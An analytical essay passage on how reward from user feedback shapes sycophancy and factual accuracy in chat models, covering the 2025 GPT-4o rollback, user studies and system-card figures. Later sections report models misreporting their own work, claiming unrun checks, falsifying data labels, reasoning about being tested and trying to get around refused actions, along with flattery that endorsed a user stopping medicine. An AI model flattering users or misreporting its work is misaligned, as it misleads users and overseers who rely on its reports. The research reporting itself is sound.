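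Better recall falls somewhere between a change in what the model represents and a change in what it says. Suppose a model has stored the capital of Australia but usually fails to retrieve it, and rewards for right answers teach it to do so. Its stored knowledge stays the same, but the state it reaches while answering now represents Canberra instead of Sydney. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a user's opinion had the opposite effect, keeping a stored fact from becoming the leading answer. There is good evidence that feedback leaves stored facts largely intact, at least after moderate training. The evidence is much weaker for the states a model computes while it answers, which both the conversation and the reward can change.

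## What deployed chat models show

Outsiders can seldom tell how feedback changed a released chat model. The clearest evidence came in spring 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT and partly explained how it had trained that version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) cites a Reddit user who wrote that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version,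 which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had ended up with supportive but disingenuous answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) described the training in more detail. OpenAI's reinforcement learning normally combines rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the Model Spec, and that users like. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that included fresher data and more use of ChatGPT's memory of its users. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

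A small calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose the main reward favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 0.2, while users' ratings favour the flattering one by 0.3. If the ratings count for 30 per cent of the total, the frank answer still leads by 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.05. Now suppose the model can also use personal details to make its flattery more pleasing, and the users' preference for it doubles to 0.6. The flattering answer then leads by 0.04, so training makes it more likely, although neither change would have reversed the order alone. (OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so generally.)

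Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

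The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good. The immediate ratings in Liang and colleagues' shop had the same weakness.

### Did users' ratings cause it?

OpenAI is better placed than anyone to know what caused the flattery, and its explanation fits Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users. But the two accounts don't establish that the ratings were the cause. OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It tests many adjustments separately before combining them, but it had no test for sycophancy, so those results could hardly show which adjustment was responsible. Neither account describes the obvious experiment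 of training the same update without the new reward to see whether the flattery goes away.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had trained on users' ratings before this update. In April, OpenAI described them as one of the signals it uses to teach its models, and in May as an additional reward that the update had introduced. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, took the May account to mean that OpenAI had never used them as an additional reward before. In a comment that appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he said that including such data at all was risky. On this evidence, users' ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

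The episode is also better evidence about flattery and bad advice than about false statements of fact, because OpenAI didn't publish any measurement of the withdrawn version's accuracy.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests of sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to let concerns about hallucination, deception, reliability and personality block a launch even when user trials looked good. Until then it had mostly used its hallucination and deception tests to track progress. It also promised to take expert testers' impressions more seriously and to publish the known limitations of each update. It planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but did not promise to stop training on their ratings. Long-term satisfaction has the same limit as Liang and colleagues' ratings after the outcome, because it reflects a bad answer only if users find out that the answer was bad.

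### What users approve of

Ratings push a model towards agreement only if users reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, in one of which people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company choosing between versions by thumbs-up ratings or return visits would probably have picked the sycophantic one.

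Carro (2024) got the opposite result with factual questions in *Flattering to Deceive*. One group answered the questions with a ChatGPT variant built to be sycophantic, and another group used the ordinary version. After a required first part, participants could choose whether to keep using the model. The group with the sycophantic version trusted its model less than the other group did, in both reports and behavior.

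The difference may arise because Carro's participants could check the answers, whereas nobody can look up who was right in a quarrel with a friend. The two studies differ in other ways, so this is only a guess, but it fits the earlier calculation, in which truthful answers win more approval once raters check often enough. It also suggests that users' ratings are most dangerous for personal advice. OpenAI admitted after the GPT-4o episode that it hadn't made personal advice a primary focus.

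Rewards can also reduce sycophancy. When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On OpenAI's own sycophancy test, where lower is better, the main chat version scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. The test closely resembled what the training rewarded, so some of the improvement may be limited to the kinds of flattery that the scoring detects.

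### Hallucination rates

Developers report their test results in documents called system cards. In its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that the reasoning model o3 hallucinated 33 per cent of the time on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, which was twice as often as its predecessor, o1. o3 also answered more questions correctly, 59 per cent compared with 47 for o1. OpenAI said this was because o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, but that more research was needed to find out why.

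If these percentages count all the questions, o1 left 37 per cent unanswered and o3 only 8. o3 scores higher when errors carry no penalty, but if each wrong answer loses a point, o1 scores higher, by 31 points to 26. Rewarding right answers without penalising wrong ones would produce this pattern, as it did in Shi and colleagues' experiments, but OpenAI hasn't published o3's rewards in enough detail to confirm the connection.

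Later figures come from different tests. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts OpenAI's SimpleQA to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates, balancing the topics and dealing with wrong answers in the key. Haas, Yona and colleagues work at Google, and Google DeepMind (2025) has used the set to compare its own models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, gives SimpleQA Verified results for two versions of Claude. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) gives OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis, which tests other companies' models, runs a separate test, AA-Omniscience.

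| Model | Test | Web search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, then o3 | PersonQA | No | 16%, then 33% hallucinated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3 Pro | SimpleQA Verified | No | 54.5%, then 72.1% right |
| Claude Opus 4.6, then Claude Mythos Preview | SimpleQA Verified | No | About 46%, then 70.2% right |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI's hallucination test | No | 10.9% hallucination rate |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI's hallucination test | Yes | 5.8% hallucination rate |
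| GPT-5.5 | AA-Omniscience | No | 57% right, about 37% wrong |

Newer models evidently store more facts, but accuracy alone doesn't show what a model does when it lacks the answer. Haas and colleagues also reported an F1 score of 55.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which combines the share of all questions it got right with the share it got right among those it attempted. Together with its accuracy of 54.5 per cent, this implies that it declined only about 4 per cent of the questions and got a little over 40 per cent wrong.

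Artificial Analysis directly measures how often models give a wrong answer instead of saying that they don't know. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right, not among all questions. GPT-5.5 got 57 per cent of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 86 per cent of the rest. The hallucination rate was 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

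Google DeepMind also runs a broader set of tests, FACTS, which includes web search and questions about images. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8 per cent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the reported error. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually difficult, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

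Choosing conversations in this way can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each make an error in 10 per cent of conversations, but in different ones. On a collection of the older model's failures, the newer one will look far more accurate although it is no better overall. How much this helped Astra depends on which earlier models the reports were about. The collection also contains only errors that a user noticed, so it is least likely to include convincing falsehoods, the kind of error that training on approval would be expected to produce.

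### Honesty about the model's own work

Chat models increasingly carry out tasks such as writing software, and then report what they did. A false report is easier to classify as dishonest than a factual error such as a wrong date, because the record of the task often shows what happened. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model needs to search for information but the search tool is broken. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left out this problem ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks designed to tempt a model into misreporting its work, for example by claiming to have run checks that it hadn't, Sol misreported four times as often as Astra.

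OpenAI also replayed about 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model and used another model to check for misconduct. Low-severity problems, such as overstating confidence or success, are common in this kind of work. The monitor flagged low-severity problems of all kinds in 13.6 per cent of Astra's tasks and 19.5 per cent of Sol's. Deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories flagged less often for Astra.

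Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo didn't regard such low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra's written reasoning referred to being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Training that rewards honest reports could make a model honest in general, or only when it expects someone to check.

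The improvement has not been steady either. The next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Anthropic publishes similar tests, and its results show how much an "honesty" figure depends on what it covers. The article with the 92 per cent honesty rate in its title also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rejected false premises only 77.2 per cent of the time. Anthropic's definition of honesty has at least five parts, ranging from asserting only what the model believes to not hedging to avoid controversy, so a single rate can't represent all of it. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination and sycophancy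 as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, so developers who train against flattery evidently have to watch for the opposite fault too.

Google has been less open about some of its models. Werth criticises the company in *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns* for not saying how often that model hallucinates or is sycophantic.

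### Less flattery, more errors

A less sycophantic model is not necessarily more truthful. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. GPT-6 Luna's score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2, and its score on the harder questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

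The shorter answers may explain some of the fall on HealthBench, where graders look for particular points and a brief answer covers fewer of them. They don't easily explain the factual errors, since a shorter answer normally makes fewer claims that could be wrong. OpenAI didn't publish comparative results for flattery, so the drawbacks of the change are better documented than the benefit.

Flattery and factual error can have separate causes, so developers have to measure both. A model that stops flattering users still lacks the facts it didn't know before, and training that changes a model's tone can interfere with how it recalls facts.

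### Why released models can't isolate feedback

The two versions of GPT-6 Luna were only three weeks apart, but most comparisons involve models that differ in nearly every way. For example, OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout its training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. Astra's more honest reports could come from any of these changes, or from greater ability, since a model that completes more tasks has fewer failures to conceal.

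Model size also affects hallucination. On PersonQA, o4-mini hallucinated even more often than o3, 48 per cent of the time, which OpenAI attributed to smaller models knowing less about the world. Web search and instructions can each make as much difference as a new generation of model. Web search nearly halved GPT-5.2's hallucination rate without further training, and OpenAI used instructions to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy overnight while it prepared to withdraw the update. Because instructions can change a model's behaviour, OpenAI tested Astra for deception without its products' standard instructions, some of which are meant to prevent deceptive behaviour. The results therefore describe the trained model better than they describe what a ChatGPT user would see.

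The tests also change between reports. In early September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refused action in 5 per cent of cases. Less than three weeks later, the figure for the same model was 7.3 per cent on a slightly updated version of the test. OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different system cards, and the older models in its tables may have been updated since their release.

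To isolate the effect of feedback, a developer would have to train copies of one base model with different rewards, keep the data, search tools and instructions the same, and test all the copies together. Researchers have done this with small models. OpenAI tests adjustments separately, which suggests it has some comparisons of this kind for its largest models, but its published explanations of the GPT-4o update don't include any.
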